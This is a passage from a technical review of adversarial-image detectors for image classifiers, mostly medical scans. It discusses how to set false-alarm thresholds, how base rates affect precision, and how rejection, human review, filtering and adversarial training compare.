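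*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) shows in a simulation that matching the target on a sample doesn't reliably keep the true rate below it. The remedy is a stricter threshold. Suppose the researcher sets it at the highest score among *n* clean images. The true false alarm rate exceeds a limit α only if all *n* images happened to come from the lower-scoring share 1 − α, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep that probability below δ, the researcher needs

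$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)},$$

a condition that also appears in *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019). For 95% confidence, this means at least 299 clean images for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. With more images than the minimum, a few scores may lie above the threshold. For 2,500 images and a limit of 1%, the number is 16, not 25.

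*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* uses 100 clean images and a target false-positive rate of 2%, so two scores lie above the threshold. By the same reasoning, the true false-positive rate would exceed 2% about two times in three.

Setting the threshold on a different kind of image can cause much larger errors than setting it on a small sample. The main detector in that work counts how many of 256 attack-related features an image activates. With the threshold set on everyday photographs, it caught 92% of the adversarial medical images from one attack, but only 69.1% of its alarms were correct. The test had 100 clean and 100 adversarial images, so the detector must have raised 41 false alarms, a rate of 41% instead of 2%. Another attack led to a different choice of features, and the medical images scored too low on them. The detector then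 raised one false alarm and missed 34% of the attacks. The clean images used to set the threshold should therefore come from the same scanner, camera or website as the images the detector will check.

The threshold can also come from the spread of the clean scores. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) adds random noise to a medical image and measures how far the classifier's prediction moves. It flags the image if the prediction moves more than two standard deviations of the movement in clean images. Across three networks, three datasets and four attacks, the average detection rate was 94.8%, with 3.0% false alarms.

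Those averages include only attacks that fooled the classifier. In a test on all 624 chest X-rays, which included failed attacks, one classifier's detection rate was 86.1%. It rose to 98.0% on the 429 X-rays for which the classifier's original prediction was close to the correct answer. A hospital couldn't select scans this way, because it doesn't know the correct answer.

### One adversarial image in 1,000

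In the combined experiment of Ozbulak and colleagues, AlexNet flagged 64% of adversarial images and 19% of clean ones, while ResNet-152 flagged 97% and 1%. Suppose each network screens 100,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial. AlexNet would flag 64 adversarial images and 18,981 clean ones, so about 0.3% of the images it flagged would be adversarial. ResNet-152 would flag 97 adversarial images and 999 clean ones, or about 9% adversarial.

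If a share π of all images is adversarial, the share of alarms that are correct (the precision) is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

where *D* is the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate.

| Adversarial images | Correct alarms, AlexNet | Correct alarms, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 77% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.3% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.34% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.0% |

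A balanced test understates the share of flagged images that would be false alarms in real use, because it has one clean image for every adversarial one, where real use might have 999. The AUC doesn't show this problem either. The precision estimate for ResNet-152 is also sensitive to rounding. Its published false positive rate of 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which gives a precision between 6% and 16% when one image in 1,000 is adversarial.

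Stefan Axelsson described this problem for network intrusion detection in 2000, as Erbacher (2022) recalls in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. Erbacher argues that the field still has no clear idea how low a false alarm rate must be. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and how much work false alarms create.

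The base rate can also change which detector is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% of alarms from an ensemble whose false alarm rate was 9.4 times as high.

If one image in 1,000 is an attack, ResNet-152's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct. The bell-curve model from the section on accuracy roughly predicts that, with the threshold raised to reach that rate, ResNet-152 would still catch about 87% of the attacks, and 46% of its alarms would be correct. AlexNet would catch only about 3% of the attacks at the same rate, so its threshold can't be raised nearly as far without missing most of them.

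The threshold can also reflect the cost of each error. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) notes that the best threshold depends on the probability of an attack. If the detector trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images and its score *s* is an accurate probability for that mixture, flagging an image is worthwhile when

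$$\frac{s}{1-s} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

where *C_F* is the cost of a false alarm and *C_M* the cost of a missed attack. At one attack in 1,000 and equal costs, the threshold is 0.999. If a missed attack costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, it falls to 0.909. Neural networks are often overconfident, so the operator should still measure the false alarm rate on clean images.

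The value of π is usually a guess, and an attacker can raise it at any time by sending more adversarial images. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on deepfake defences, recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible values of π. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks may be more common and a false alarm is easier to justify.

### Rejecting the image, asking a person or using a second model

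Rejecting flagged images is the simplest response, but with AlexNet it would discard 19% of clean images. Methods that train a classifier to reject images have to penalize rejection, because without a penalty the system could reject everything. *ATRO* (2020) sets the penalty for each rejection between 0 and 1/2, compared with 1 for a wrong label. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) applies the full penalty for rejecting a clean image and allows a lower one for larger perturbations.

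Attackers also learn from a rejection that they need to try again. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of getting past ResNet-152, an attacker would have an even chance of success within 23 attempts. The operator should therefore limit how many rejected images one user can send.

Having a person review flagged images keeps the clean ones in use but takes time. At 30 seconds per image, reviewing AlexNet's 19,045 alarms would take about 159 hours, or two and a half hours for each attack found. Reviewing ResNet-152's 1,096 alarms would take about nine hours, or less than six minutes per attack.

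Reviewers should label the image rather than decide whether someone has tampered with it. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, five breast radiologists looked for altered mammograms and found between 29% and 71% of them. A generative network had changed the parts of those images that matter for diagnosis, whereas FGSM and PGD add faint pixel noise. A radiologist may see no sign of such noise but can still read the scan correctly. Hiding the classifier's answer from reviewers would help, since seeing it could influence their reading.

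A second model can classify flagged images faster than a person but makes more mistakes. It can be the original classifier, run again on a filtered copy of the image. Xu and colleagues tested a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 block. On ImageNet, it raised the classifier's average accuracy on adversarial images from 2.78% to 68.11%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 69.70% to 65.40%. Accuracy on filtered adversarial images varied greatly by attack and was only 22% for FGSM and 28% for BIM.

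Filtering only the flagged images would reduce the loss on clean ones. If filtering all clean images causes an average loss of 4.3 points, the loss would fall to about 0.8 points with AlexNet's 19% false alarm rate and about 0.04 points with ResNet-152's 1%. An attacker who knew about the filter would account for it in the attack, so the adversarial results would probably be worse.

If the second model uses random noise, the same image may get a different answer each time. *FlowPure* (2025), which describes a method for removing perturbations, therefore reports both average accuracy over repeated submissions and a worst case, in which an attack counts as successful if any submission succeeds.

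### Removing flagged scans or training the classifier to resist attacks

Joel and colleagues ran their ResNet-50 detector on equal numbers of clean scans and scans perturbed with BIM at ε = 0.004, removed the scans it flagged, and gave the rest to the VGG16 classifier. They compared this with adversarial training of the classifier, in which half the images in each batch were adversarial.

| Diagnostic accuracy | No defence | Detector | Adversarial training | Both |
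|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 50.58% | 75.63% | 75.76% | 77.59% |
| Mammography | 50.18% | 76.43% | 66.61% | 70.36% |
| Brain MRI | 50.00% | 74.07% | 87.88% | 79.99% |

Joel and colleagues conclude that detection and adversarial training are about equally effective. But the scoring treats them differently. A clean scan that the detector wrongly removes counts as an error, while an adversarial scan that it correctly removes leaves the calculation. If *F* is the false alarm rate, *M* the share of adversarial scans missed, and *A* the classifier's accuracy on the clean or adversarial scans that get through, the score is

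$$\frac{(1-F)\,A_{\text{clean}} + M A_{\text{adv}}}{1+M}.$$

With a perfect detector, both *F* and *M* are zero, and the score equals the classifier's accuracy on clean scans. That accuracy was 75.4% on CT and 76.4% on mammograms, nearly identical to the scores in the table. An adversarially trained classifier must diagnose every scan, including the attacked ones.

The mammograms show how much this matters, because the detector made almost no errors on them. Out of every 100 scans submitted:

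| | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Detector | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Adversarial training | 67 | 33 | 0 |

The detector prevents more wrong diagnoses but leaves half the patients without a diagnosis. It is the better choice if leaving a scan undiagnosed is less than about 43% as bad as diagnosing it wrongly. That could be true if a radiologist reads every removed scan. Joel and colleagues say clinicians should closely supervise these systems.

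On MRI, the detector's false alarm and miss rates add up to about 28%, and fewer than half of the submitted scans could have been diagnosed correctly. With adversarial training, 87.88% were diagnosed correctly. Adding the detector to the adversarially trained classifier lowered that share to 79.99%, probably in part because the detector removed clean scans that the classifier would have gotten right.

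The comparison would also change if attacks were rare. If one scan in 1,000 were an attack, the mammogram classifier would be about 76.3% accurate with no defence. Adding a detector with ResNet-152's error rates would lower accuracy to 75.6%, because it would wrongly remove about ten clean scans for every attack it caught.

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy even more in that situation. If the detector again removed every adversarial mammogram in the combined test, the adversarially trained classifier was 70.36% accurate on clean scans, six points below the original classifier.

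Joel and colleagues don't say whether they made new adversarial scans to attack the adversarially trained classifier. If they reused scans made to fool the original classifier, the results for adversarial training are probably too high.
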